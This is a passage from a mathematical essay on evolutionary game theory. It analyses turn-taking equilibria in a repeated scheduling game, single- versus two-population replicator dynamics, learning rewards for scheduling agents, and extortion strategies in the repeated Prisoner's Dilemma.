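| PPA's move | P | A | P | A |
| APA's move | A | P | A | P |
| PPA's cost | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| APA's cost | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

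The APA player pays 1 + p in rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on. With discounting, this sums to

(1 + p)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = (1 + p)/(1 − δ²)

Multiplying this sum by 1 − δ gives a weighted average per round, (1 + p)/(1 + δ). The PPA player pays the same amounts one round later, so that player's average is δ(1 + p)/(1 + δ).

The other encounters are simpler. Any two players who use PPP or PPA stay at P forever and pay 1 per round. When PPP meets APA, the APA player goes Away once, gets nothing in return and stays at P from then on. The PPP player pays 0 in the first round and 1 afterwards, an average of δ, while the APA player averages (1 − δ)(1 + p) + δ. Two APA players fare worst. Both go Away, both copy that move, and they stay there forever at a cost of 2 + p. The full matrix of costs is:

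| Own rule | against PPP | against PPA | against APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 1 | 1 | δ |
| PPA | 1 | 1 | δ(1 + p)/(1 + δ) |
| APA | (1 − δ)(1 + p) + δ | (1 + p)/(1 + δ) | 2 + p |

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, which means that the game lasts 20 rounds on average, the numbers are:

| Own rule | against PPP | against PPA | against APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 1 | 1 | 0.950 |
| PPA | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
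| APA | 1.025 | 0.769 | 2.500 |

### When turn-taking is an equilibrium

The best reply to APA is PPA, at a cost of 0.731, and the best reply to PPA is APA, at 0.769. Each best reply is unique, so PPA against APA is a strict, asymmetric equilibrium.

The general condition is that p is less than δ. A player whose turn it is to go Away gets p less than by staying at P, but avoids a loss of 1 in the next round, which is worth δ today. Going Away is therefore better when p is less than δ. The other player faces the same choice one round later, so the same condition applies to both.

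The equilibrium remains strict even if the players can use any of the eight rules, which is unusual for a repeated game. During turn-taking, each player uses all three letters of the code: the opening move, the reply to P and the reply to A. Changing any letter therefore changes what the player does and lowers their payoff.

Turn-taking lasts only if neither player makes a mistake. If one player stays at P when it was time to go Away, both play P from then on. If one goes Away out of turn, both go Away from then on and incur a cost of 2 + p in every round. The costs above do not account for such errors.

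Perera and colleagues list three further equilibria, in which both players always stay at P: PPP against PPP, PPA against PPA, and PPP against PPA. Under their own matrix, the first is an equilibrium when p is less than δ, but the other two require p to be at least δ, when players are too impatient to benefit from turn-taking. Against PPA, a player's cost is 1 with PPP or PPA but (1 + p)/(1 + δ) with APA, which is less than 1 exactly when p is less than δ. In the example, switching to APA would cut the cost from 1 to 0.769.

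When a few APA players enter a population of PPA players, APA spreads because PPA against PPA is not an equilibrium. If it were, the population could resist them.

### One population

Suppose first that all players belong to one population and that nobody uses PPP. A rare APA player almost always meets PPA and saves 1 − 0.769 = 0.231 compared with another PPA player. But as APA spreads, its users increasingly meet each other, and then each of them pays 2.5 where a PPA player would have paid 0.731. If a is the share of APA, the advantage of APA over PPA is

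0.231(1 − a) − 1.769a = 0.231 − 2a

and the replicator equation becomes

da/dt = a(1 − a)(0.231 − 2a)

The share of APA settles where the advantage is zero. For general p and δ, this is at

a = (δ − p)/(2(1 + δ))

which is about 11.5% in the example. The other 88.5% use PPA. Near this mix, disturbances shrink at a rate of about 0.204. A few PPP players would not upset it either, because they would pay 0.994 when the average is 0.969. Nor would any of the five remaining memory-one rules. The best of them is APP, which goes Away once and then always stays at P, and it would pay 0.983.

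This population is only slightly better off than one that never cooperates and pays 1. Splitting the average cost by type of encounter shows why:

| Encounter | Share of encounters | Average cost per player | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA with PPA | 78.3% | 1.00 | 0.783 |
| PPA with APA | 20.4% | 0.75 | 0.153 |
| APA with APA | 1.3% | 2.50 | 0.033 |
| All | 100% | | 0.969 |

Only about a fifth of encounters lead to turn-taking. These encounters lower the average cost by 0.051, but the rare meetings between two APA players raise it by 0.020. The net reduction is 0.031, an eighth of the 0.25 reduction if every pair took turns.

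A planner who could choose the shares would hardly do better than the stable mix. If a fraction a uses APA and the rest use PPA, the average cost is 1 − 0.5a + 2a². Its minimum is 0.96875, at a = 12.5%, compared with 0.96893 in the stable mix. The two mixes converge as δ approaches 1. Random matching within one pool, rather than the players' selfishness, keeps the average cost from falling further. Creating more pairs in which one player starts Away requires more APA players, who then clash more often.

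Behind this lies a simple fact about symmetry. Two players who use the same deterministic rule from the same starting position always make the same move, so they can never take turns. In a single population, turn-taking therefore requires a mix of rules, and a mix always produces some pairs of identical players. (Rules that randomise can break the tie after a clash.)

Language models are a recent example of identical players who fail to divide the roles. *Cheap Talk* paired copies of a model for ten rounds of Snowdrift, another name for Hawk–Dove, without letting them exchange messages.

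*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in these experiments both players switched their action after every round in 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen agents and 526 of 599 pairs of Granite agents. The agents had no way to settle who should start, and most of these pairs switched in step, cooperating in one round and clashing in the next. Of the pairs that switched every round, only 11.8% of the Qwen pairs and 20.3% of the Granite pairs took turns.

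### Two populations

With two populations, the advantage of APA in each depends on how common it is in the other. If a₁ and a₂ are the two shares of APA, and nobody uses PPP, then

da₁/dt = a₁(1 − a₁)(0.231 − 2a₂)

da₂/dt = a₂(1 − a₂)(0.231 − 2a₁)

The state in which 11.5% of each population uses APA is still an equilibrium, but it is now a saddle, as in Hawk–Dove. A small disturbance shrinks at rate 0.204 if it shifts both populations equally in the same direction, and grows at that rate if it shifts them equally in opposite directions. For example, if 10% of the first population and 13% of the second use APA, then APA has a disadvantage of 0.029 in the first population and loses share there, while in the second it has an advantage of 0.031 and gains share. The gap widens until the first population uses only PPA and the second only APA.

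Every encounter is then between a player who opens with P and one who opens with A, so every pair takes turns. The average cost is 0.75. The population that opens with A has a slightly higher cost, 0.769 against 0.731, because it sacrifices first. The inequality is much smaller than in Hawk–Dove, where the hawks earned five times as much as the doves, and it vanishes as δ approaches 1.

Perera and colleagues give formulas for the four eigenvalues at this equilibrium. As at the corners of Hawk–Dove, each matches a loss from switching, with a minus sign:

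| Switch | Cost before and after | Eigenvalue | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA to PPP | 0.731 to 0.950 | δ(p − δ)/(1 + δ) | −0.219 |
| PPA to APA | 0.731 to 2.500 | −(2 + p + δ)/(1 + δ) | −1.769 |
| APA to PPP | 0.769 to 1.000 | (p − δ)/(1 + δ) | −0.231 |
| APA to PPA | 0.769 to 1.000 | (p − δ)/(1 + δ) | −0.231 |

All four eigenvalues are negative when p is less than δ, so turn-taking is asymptotically stable, as every strict equilibrium is. The first is δ times the third because the PPA player gives up the same bargain one round later. As δ falls towards p, three eigenvalues approach zero, and the pull back to turn-taking becomes very weak.

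Neither model guarantees cooperation. If nobody uses APA, PPP and PPA cost the same, so every mix of the two is a rest point. APA costs 0.025 more than staying at P against PPP but 0.231 less against PPA, so it fails to spread only if more than about 90% of the opponents use PPP. A single population above that share stays at a cost of 1, as do two populations if both are above it. These states are not asymptotically stable, because PPP and PPA tie there. How often two populations end up in such states depends on the starting mix and on patience.

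Perera and colleagues call a single population "inadequate" for this game because its turn-taking equilibrium is asymmetric. They are right if the aim is to test whether turn-taking can be stable, since a single population has no state that represents it. But the one-population model still predicts that about one pair in five takes turns when households copy one another and meet at random. As in Hawk–Dove, the payoff matrix doesn't determine which model fits a real group.

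### Repeated Snowdrift in a single population

Ramazi and Cao (2019), in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, fully describe the dynamics of a single population in a closely related case. Two players play a fixed number of rounds of Snowdrift, each using one of four rules. ALLC always cooperates, and ALLD always defects. TFT (tit-for-tat) opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's previous move, while STFT (suspicious tit-for-tat) opens with defection and then does the same. If going Away counts as cooperation, ALLD, TFT and STFT correspond respectively to PPP, APA and PPA in the scheduling game.

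The underlying games differ in whether it pays to cooperate against a defector in a single round. In Snowdrift it does, so each round of turn-taking is an equilibrium on its own, and turn-taking remains an equilibrium even when the players know which round is last.

In the Hawk–Dove payoffs used earlier, alternating between 15 and 3 earns an average of 9, exactly as much as two doves who share. Ramazi and Cao also consider payoffs for which alternating is better. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection pays 2, and if only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 3 and the defector 6. Alternating then pays 4.5. Over eight rounds, the average payoffs per round are:

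| Own rule | against ALLC | against TFT | against STFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 4 | 4 | 3.875 | 3 |
| TFT | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.125 |
| STFT | 4.25 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| ALLD | 6 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |

Ramazi and Cao prove that a population that starts with all four rules almost always ends as a mix of either ALLC and ALLD or TFT and STFT. Their proof tracks the ratios of ALLC to TFT and of ALLD to STFT. ALLC and TFT earn the same against each other and against themselves, so only the other two rules can change the ratio between them. ALLC earns more than TFT against ALLD but less against STFT. In the example, ALLC therefore gains on TFT whenever the ratio of ALLD to STFT is above 5/7, and ALLD gains on STFT whenever the ratio of ALLC to TFT is above 8/7.

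The two ratios reinforce each other. If both start above their thresholds, both keep rising, and only ALLC and ALLD remain. If both start below, both keep falling, and the population ends with TFT and STFT. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on which ratio crosses its threshold first. A mix of all four rules is a saddle point on the boundary between the two basins of attraction, so small disturbances push the population off it. Ramazi and Cao show that the population converges to a rest point from every start, for all Snowdrift payoffs and any number of rounds, so it cannot cycle.

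In the example, the first mix has one third ALLC and two thirds ALLD and earns 3.33 per round. The second has five sixths TFT and one sixth STFT and earns 4.08. Ramazi and Cao conclude that adding the two copying rules promotes cooperation. This is correct within a single population, where the share of cooperative moves is 1/3 in the first mix and 5/6 in the second. But only 28% of pairs in the second mix take turns. Most pairs are two TFT players, who cooperate throughout and earn 4, and about 3% are two STFT players, who defect throughout and earn 2.

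The payoff table also shows what two populations would do, although Ramazi and Cao do not study them. TFT and STFT are the best replies to each other, and so are ALLC and ALLD. Each best reply is unique, so both pairs are strict equilibria, and two populations can settle on either. The first pair divides the roles fairly, and TFT and STFT players each earn 4.5 because eight rounds give each of them four turns. The second is permanently unequal, with ALLC players earning 3 and ALLD players 6. The average payoff is 4.5 in both cases, more than in either mix.

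The number of rounds matters too. With an odd number, the STFT player gets the better role in both the first and the last round. Suppose the game lasts three rounds and mutual cooperation gives each player 4.8 instead of 4. Against STFT, TFT then earns 12 and ALLC earns 12.6, so TFT is no longer the best reply and turn-taking is no longer an equilibrium. In the single population, TFT and STFT die out and only the mix of ALLC and ALLD remains. With an even number of rounds and the same payoffs, the population can instead end with ALLC and TFT players who always cooperate. They earn 4.8 per round, more than the average of 4.5 they would get by taking turns.

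Some of Ramazi and Cao's conclusions depend on there being one population. They show that the mix of ALLC and ALLD is asymptotically stable for all Snowdrift payoffs. With two populations, it is a saddle for all of these payoffs. They also suggest that an authority could steer the share of each type by changing the payoffs, for example through taxes. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 5 instead of 4, the share of ALLC players in the mix would rise from one third to one half. If there were two populations, one already all ALLC and the other all ALLD, the same change would not affect the shares, because defecting against a cooperator would still yield 6 and cooperating would still be the best reply to a defector.

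## Which equilibrium two populations reach: starting mix, patience and added rewards

Turn-taking in the scheduling game is stable whenever p is less than δ, but stability only describes what happens after a small disturbance, and two populations may rarely get close enough to turn-taking for it to matter. To find out how often they do, Perera and colleagues ran the two-population replicator equations from 1,000 random starting mixes of PPP, PPA and APA, with p = 0.5. At δ = 0.51, most runs ended in mixtures of PPP and PPA, where everyone stays at the preferred time and loses 1 per round. At δ = 0.95, many more runs ended in turn-taking, with one population using only PPA and the other only APA.

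Turn-taking is a strict equilibrium at both values of δ, so the difference must lie in the basins of attraction.

### How many PPA players it takes

As long as nobody uses APA, every mix of PPP and PPA, from all PPP to all PPA, is a rest point. Only some of these rest points resist APA.

Let q be the share of PPA among a population's members who do not use APA, and suppose that a few APA players appear in the other population. Compared with someone who always stays at P, an APA player pays p(1 − δ) more against PPP and (δ − p)/(1 + δ) less against PPA. The loss and the saving balance when q equals

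q* = p(1 − δ) / [p(1 − δ) + (δ − p)/(1 + δ)]

The APA players in the other population die out below q* and spread above it. A state without cooperation is therefore secure only if both populations are below q*.

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.51, the loss against PPP is 0.245 and the saving against PPA is only 0.0066, so q* is 97.4%. The game lasts about two rounds on average. A player who goes Away in the first round gives up 0.5 for a 51% chance of avoiding a loss of 1 in the second, which is barely worth it even if the partner is certain to reciprocate. With δ = 0.95, q* drops to 9.8%.

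The same quantities show how often two populations can end up without cooperation. While some opponents use APA, PPA costs less than PPP, because a PPA player keeps the exchange going. So q never falls, and two populations can end without cooperation only if both start below q*. If every possible starting mix is equally likely, q is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and both populations start below q* with probability q* × q*. This gives an upper limit on the share of non-cooperative outcomes:

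| δ | Average number of rounds | q* | Upper limit on non-cooperative outcomes | Weakest eigenvalue at turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2 | 97.4% | 95% | −0.003 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 76.2% | 58% | −0.038 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 37.5% | 14% | −0.133 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 9.8% | 1% | −0.219 |

At δ = 0.51, the true share is not far below the limit. PPA gains on PPP at a rate of at most 0.0034, so APA usually dies out before q changes much. Almost all the remaining starts lead to turn-taking, although this can be slow if APA first becomes very rare.

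The last column shows that impatience also weakens the pull towards turn-taking once the populations are close to it. The four eigenvalues are about −1.99, −0.0066, −0.0066 and −0.0034 at δ = 0.51, compared with −1.77, −0.231, −0.231 and −0.219 at δ = 0.95. In the slowest direction, a disturbance takes about 205 time units to halve at δ = 0.51 and about 3 at δ = 0.95. The eigenvalue largest in magnitude hardly changes because it reflects the loss when both players go Away, which is severe however patient they are.

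Uniformly random starts are only a convention. Households that have never coordinated would probably start close to PPP, and patience may then not be enough to produce cooperation. If each population starts with 95% PPP, 4% PPA and 1% APA, q is about 4% and cooperation fails even at δ = 0.95.

Economists use a similar threshold for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) measures the basin of attraction of "always defect" as the highest probability of facing a cooperator at which always defecting is still the best choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, with tit-for-tat as the cooperative rule, this probability falls from 100% at δ = 0.5 to about 6% at δ = 0.9.

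Patience doesn't ensure that a population reaches the best of several cooperative equilibria. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyzes a single population in which each player follows a fixed sequence of moves, and a pair starts again from the beginning whenever their moves differ. Cooperating from the first round is not stable, because a defector could exploit the partner after every restart. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and very patient players, a stable sequence needs at least two rounds of mutual defection before cooperation begins. Sequences with longer "hazing periods" waste more rounds, but Russell and colleagues find that these sequences have larger basins of attraction.

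Their formula for the contest with permanent defection suggests one reason. A sequence that defects twice before cooperating gains on permanent defection only if more than a third of the two groups' combined members use it, but for a sequence that defects five times the threshold is only a ninth. Against a permanent defector, players using the longer sequence get the worst payoff in one round out of six rather than one out of three, so they can survive while they are rare.

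### A reward for taking turns

Most households are not patient enough to wait for δ to approach 1. Perera and colleagues therefore consider households that delegate scheduling to software agents, whose designers can add a bonus to the signal the agents learn from. An agent receives the bonus if it has cooperated, its own cost is below the average cost, and the population's cost is below the population's average. The size of the bonus is

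I = Ω × (cost of cooperation) / (the agent's total cost)

The cost of cooperation is the difference between what the agent paid and what it would have paid with the best reply to everyone else's schedule. The designer chooses a large number for Ω. An agent can calculate all this from total demand and prices, without knowing other households' preferences.

Of the pairings among the three rules, only PPA against APA meets all the conditions. When two APA players meet, both go Away, but their costs are high. An APA player who meets PPP also goes Away, but has a cost above 1. Perera and colleagues therefore subtract Ω(1 − δ) from both players' costs in the cost matrix when PPA meets APA and leave the other entries unchanged. The factor 1 − δ converts a single bonus of Ω into an average per round.

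This simplifies the formula. In a turn-taking pair, each turn Away costs 1 + p where staying at P would have cost 1, so the formula would give a bonus of Ω × p/(1 + p), which is a third of Ω at p = 0.5. They use Ω = 100, and even a third of that is large compared with the total cost to a player who never cooperates, which is about 2 over the whole game at δ = 0.51 and 20 at δ = 0.95.

With this reward, the simulated populations converged to turn-taking at both values of δ, and each population was equally likely to play Away in the first round. Excluding the reward, their cost fell from 1 to about 0.75.

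This happens because the bonus increases the saving from meeting PPA by Ω(1 − δ), which lowers the threshold q* to about 0.5% at either value of δ. Both populations start below this threshold in only about one in 40,000 uniformly random starts. A much smaller bonus would have nearly the same effect. At δ = 0.51, Ω = 4.5 lowers q* to 10%, about its value at δ = 0.95 without any reward.

Perera and colleagues write that the reward leaves the pure equilibria unchanged, which is true if δ is greater than p. If δ is smaller, the reward creates a turn-taking equilibrium that the actual costs would not support. At δ = 0.3, for example, the household whose agent opens with Away pays 1.15 per round and the other pays 0.35. The average is still 0.75, but the first household would be better off if nobody cooperated. The reported saving at very low δ therefore averages a large gain for one household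 and a loss for the other.

### The same reward in a single population

The reward works because each population can specialise in one rule. In a single population that isn't possible, and the same reward raises costs.

At δ = 0.95 and without the reward, such a population settles at 11.5% APA. With Ω = 100, each player in a turn-taking pair receives a bonus of 5 per round. If a is the share of APA, its advantage over PPA changes from 0.231 − 2a to 5.231 − 12a. The share of APA now settles at 43.6%, with the following effect on actual costs:

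| Encounter | Average cost per player | Share without reward | Share with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA with PPA | 1.00 | 78.3% | 31.8% |
| PPA with APA | 0.75 | 20.4% | 49.2% |
| APA with APA | 2.50 | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Average cost | | 0.969 | 1.162 |

The share of pairs that take turns more than doubles. But nearly a fifth of pairs now consist of two APA players who stay Away forever, and they account for 0.475 of the average cost of 1.162. The population would be better off never cooperating, since everyone's cost would then be 1. The agents' learning signal doesn't show this because it includes the bonus, which brings their average cost to about −1.30.

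A smaller reward hardly helps, since even the best value of Ω, about 0.5, lowers the average cost by only 0.0002. When Ω is above about 11, the reward makes the population worse off than if it never cooperated. The full rule might limit the damage, because it withholds the reward when the population's cost is above its average, whereas the matrix includes it for every turn-taking pair, whatever the population's cost. Still, a designer who chose Ω = 100 because it works for two populations could raise everyone's costs by releasing the agents into a single population where any two can meet.

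### When only one population adopts the reward

Because new technology rarely reaches everyone at once, Perera and colleagues gave the reward to one population, the adopters, and left the other's costs unchanged. They found that both populations had lower costs than when neither had the reward. At low δ, the non-adopters benefited more because the adopters were more likely to open with Away.

A reward on one side is enough because turn-taking requires APA to spread in only one population. At δ = 0.51, APA spreads among the adopters as soon as q among the non-adopters exceeds 0.5%, so less than 0.5% of uniformly random starts can end without cooperation. Without the reward, up to 95% could.

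The roles are unequal because the two populations give up APA at different points. Suppose that both use only PPA and APA, still at δ = 0.51. Non-adopters do better with PPA once more than 0.3% of the adopters use APA. Adopters keep gaining from APA until 49% of the non-adopters use it. From most starts, this favours the outcome in which the adopters open Away. (The bonus also makes the adopters' population change faster, which can work in the other direction if the non-adopters start with a lot of APA.)

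At δ = 0.51, the two roles have very different costs. The player who opens Away has a cost of 0.993, a reduction of less than 1%, while the partner's cost is 0.507, a reduction of almost half. At δ = 0.95, the costs are much closer, at 0.769 and 0.731 respectively.

Perera and colleagues conclude that adopters "are not structurally penalized". Relative to never cooperating, this is true whenever δ is greater than p, because both roles then have a cost below 1. It isn't true for less patient players, with δ less than p, because the non-adopters' best reply to APA is then PPP, so they stop returning favours. Adopters who continue to open Away have a cost above 1 until APA disappears among them and both populations return to where they started.

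For very patient players, the reward should be compared with the turn-taking they would almost always reach without it, rather than with never cooperating. At δ = 0.95, at least 99% of uniformly random starts lead to turn-taking without any reward. Each population is equally likely to get either role, so its expected cost is about 0.75. If adopting the reward meant always opening Away, the adopters' cost would be slightly higher, at 0.769, so they would have no reason to adopt it.

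Perera and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that adopting is advantageous whether or not the opponent adopts, but their result for low δ contradicts it. The costs of two players who take turns always add up to 1 + p, or 1.5 here. If both populations adopt, each is equally likely to get either role, so each has an expected cost of 0.75. If only one adopts and the non-adopters have a lower expected cost than the adopters, the non-adopters' expected cost must be below 0.75, so adopting too would raise it.

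Adoption therefore has the same structure as Hawk–Dove. Each population prefers the other to adopt, but would rather adopt alone than have nobody adopt. A market could settle with one population adopting and the other free-riding.

Harmful free-riding of this kind does not arise in games where everyone agrees on the best equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, study a game in which two players either hunt a stag together or forage alone. Suppose a joint hunt pays each player 2, foraging pays 1, and hunting alone pays −1. A selfish player will hunt only if the other player hunts with probability above two thirds, while a player who weights both players' payoffs equally will hunt if that probability is above one third. Making one player prosocial enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting, and in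 their simulations of two learning agents it worked almost as well as changing both.

In the Stag Hunt, the player whose goals change benefits fully from the better outcome, because neither role in a joint hunt is worse than the other. Players in the scheduling game agree that turn-taking is better than congestion but disagree about who should go first. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that caring about the other player's payoff may backfire in games without the structure of a Stag Hunt.

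The term "early adopters" also describes a different situation from the one in the simulations, where a whole population adopts the reward at once and meets only non-adopters. In a real market, a few households would adopt first, and they might meet one another and compare their costs with those of neighbours who had not adopted.

### Newcomers, other rules and larger groups

The replicator equation never reintroduces a rule that has disappeared, which matters when rest points form a continuum. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) analyses this problem in a small bargaining game between two populations. A proposer makes a high or a low offer. A high offer gives both players 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and gives both nothing if the responder refuses. When all offers are high, responders who would accept a low offer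 earn the same as those who would refuse it, so every mix of the two is a rest point. Proposers keep making high offers as long as fewer than two thirds of responders would accept a low one.

Gale and colleagues then add a small, constant inflow of players who choose at random. Newcomers who make low offers give responders a reason to accept them, while newcomers among the responders pull that population back towards an even mix. High offers survive only if the inflow among responders is more than about 5.8 times as strong as the inflow among proposers. The ratio matters even when both inflows are tiny, because nothing else moves the populations along the line of rest points.

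The mixes of PPP and PPA form the same kind of continuum. Suppose newcomers arrive at a low rate in both populations and are equally likely to use each of the three rules. They pull the mix of PPP and PPA towards half and half, and those who use APA give PPA a slight advantage. At δ = 0.95, half is far above the threshold of 9.8%, so APA eventually spreads from any start and the non-cooperative outcome disappears. At δ = 0.51, q settles at about 50%, well below the threshold of 97.4%, so the non-cooperative outcome survives. The change occurs at about δ = 0.6.

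Newcomers would therefore sharpen the contrast between patient and impatient populations beyond what the simulations show. They could also end turn-taking among impatient players, because at δ = 0.51 an inflow of 1% per unit of time exceeds the weakest pull back to turn-taking, which is 0.34%.

Limiting the game to three rules may bias the results too. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) compares small, hand-picked sets of rules with larger ones in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model with only "always cooperate", "always defect" and tit-for-tat overestimates cooperation compared with one that includes every rule based on the opponent's last move. García and Traulsen recommend including all rules of the same complexity, at least as a check. The scheduling study, which García co-wrote, lists all eight such rules but simulates only the three that appear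 in its equilibria. Turn-taking remains a strict equilibrium when all eight are available, but the size of its basin could change considerably, because a random start would then include many players who go Away regardless of what they get in return.

Longer memory would also threaten stability. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) shows that in repeated games with a conflict between individual and collective interests, no equilibrium is completely secure if the game is likely enough to continue. A rule that does equally well can always drift into the population and give an advantage to a second rule that could not have spread before. In the scheduling game, the first rule could take turns like PPA or APA but react differently to a move that never occurs during turn-taking.

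Basin sizes also depend on how players learn. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies the basin of grim trigger for learning agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. For an intermediate range of discount factors, its basin contains between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting states, whatever the agents' learning rate and inertia. If agents are patient and rarely explore, the basin can be larger when they update their estimates gradually than when they replace them completely at every update.

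Results for pairs may not carry over to larger groups either. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested the Stag Hunt with five players. Making one player care about the others greatly improved the outcome when that player was in the centre and the other four were connected only to them, but when all five were connected to each other, making several players care sometimes made no difference. Electricity prices connect all the households in a market. If more than two households take turns running their appliances, they must also agree on how many should run them at once.

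## Extortion and unequal speeds of change

Turn-taking gives both sides nearly the same payoff, and neither side gains by changing its rule. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma allows a more lopsided outcome, in which one side always cooperates and the other takes most of the benefit. This outcome is not an equilibrium, so how long it lasts depends on how fast each side changes.

Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors earn 0. If only one player cooperates, that player gets −1 and the other gets 3. The game continues indefinitely, and payoffs are undiscounted averages per round.

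### A rule that fixes the ratio of gains

An extortion strategy is a memory-one strategy that holds a player's gain above mutual defection at a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered these strategies and called the multiple the extortion factor, χ. With the payoffs above, one strategy with χ = 2 never cooperates after the opponent has defected, and cooperates with probability 5/7 after the opponent has cooperated:

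| Who cooperated last round | Extortioner's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 5/7 | −2/7 |
| Only the opponent | 3 | −1 | 5/7 | +5/7 |
| Only the extortioner | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round minus its previous move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, this change equals the extortioner's payoff minus twice the opponent's, all divided by seven.

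*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a short proof that such a rule fixes the relation between the two average payoffs. Over N rounds, the changes in the extortioner's chance of cooperating add up to the chance at the end minus the chance at the start. This sum always lies between −1 and 1, so the average change per round approaches zero as N grows. The average change also equals the extortioner's average payoff minus twice the opponent's, all divided by seven. In the long run, the extortioner's average payoff must therefore be exactly twice the opponent's. The proof holds however the opponent plays.

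For other payoffs and extortion factors, the change has to equal

φ[(own payoff − P) − χ(opponent's payoff − P)]

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and φ is a positive number small enough to keep all the chances between 0 and 1.

An opponent who cooperates in a fraction f of rounds receives cooperation in a fraction 5f/7 of all rounds, and so earns 3 × 5f/7 − f = 8f/7 per round on average. The extortioner earns 16f/7. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, which yields 1.14 for the opponent and 2.29 for the extortioner. Defecting to punish the extortioner also lowers the opponent's own payoff.

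Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that keeps adjusting its strategy in small steps that raise its own score. They used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the opponent ended up cooperating fully. It earned 1.59 and the extortioner 3.94, although both would have earned 3 by cooperating with each other. Refusing to cooperate is pointless if the extortioner's strategy is fixed. But an opponent who realises that the extortioner might change strategy can refuse to cooperate until it offers better terms, which turns the game into a bargaining problem.

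### Extortion in one population

Extortioners do poorly against each other. If each must gain twice as much as the other, both gain nothing. Each defection provokes another, and once both have defected, neither ever cooperates again.

Hilbe and colleagues derive the payoffs among several well-known rules. The table includes win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise:

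| Own rule | against extortion | against always cooperate | against always defect | against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion (χ = 2) | 0 | 2.29 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Always cooperate | 1.14 | 2 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Always defect | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.42 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 2 |

Among extortioners, a lone cooperator earns 1.14 while everyone else earns nothing, so cooperators spread. If no other rules are present, the population settles at one fifth extortioners and four fifths cooperators. Everyone then earns 1.83, less than the 2 they would earn if nobody extorted.

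Defectors can invade this mix because they earn 2.4 against it. Win-stay, lose-shift can invade too, with about 2.08. Hilbe and colleagues write that tit-for-tat can also invade, but under their payoffs it cannot. It earns 2 against a cooperator and 0 against an extortioner, or 1.6 against the mix. Tit-for-tat earns less than the residents for any benefit and cost and any extortion factor above 1, because extortioners earn more than tit-for-tat against cooperators, and neither earns anything against extortioners.

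Extortion can nevertheless help cooperation start. Win-stay, lose-shift spreads in a population of defectors only if it starts with more than half of the population. Extortioners earn the same as defectors there, so their number can drift upward by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift does better than extortioners once they are common, and it then takes over. Hilbe and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of finite populations with occasional mutations.

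When they allowed every memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, of up to about ten players, because players cannot meet themselves. Suppose that two players use win-stay, lose-shift and three use extortion with χ = 100. Each extortioner meets two other extortioners and two win-stay, lose-shift players, and earns 0.57 on average. Each win-stay, lose-shift player meets only one other of its kind and earns 0.51. In a very large population with the same shares, the extortioners would earn 0.45 and the win-stay, lose-shift players 0.81.

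Two other studies reached similar conclusions about large populations. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) concerns zero-determinant rules, which enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs and include extortion. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that a population restricted to these rules always evolves toward the generous ones. Players who use generous rules accept a larger share of any loss relative to full cooperation, and they do well against each other.

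### A second population removes only one obstacle

With two populations, extortioners in the first never meet each other. If the second population consists of cooperators, every extortioner earns 2.29 however common extortion becomes. Cooperation is also the best reply there, because a defector in the second population would earn 0 instead of 1.14.

But extortion is not a best reply to cooperation, because a member of the first population who always defected would earn 3 instead of 2.29. The state is therefore a saddle, not a Nash equilibrium. A few defectors die out in the second population at rate 1.14 but spread in the first at rate 0.71, the difference between those two payoffs.

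Separating the populations does not remove this second obstacle. In the table, "always defect" earns at least as much as extortion against every opponent, and more against cooperators. Under the replicator equation, extortioners therefore never increase relative to defectors, whatever mix of opponents they face.

A slower first population can only delay the collapse. Suppose it starts with 90% extortioners and 10% defectors, and everyone in the second population either always cooperates or always defects. Cooperation spreads in the second population as long as more than 7/15 of the first, about 47%, are extortioners. The share of extortioners takes at least 3.3 units of time to fall that far if both populations change at the same speed, and at least 650 if the first changes at 1/200 of that speed. After that, cooperation declines in the second population until nobody earns anything.

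### Hosts with their own symbionts

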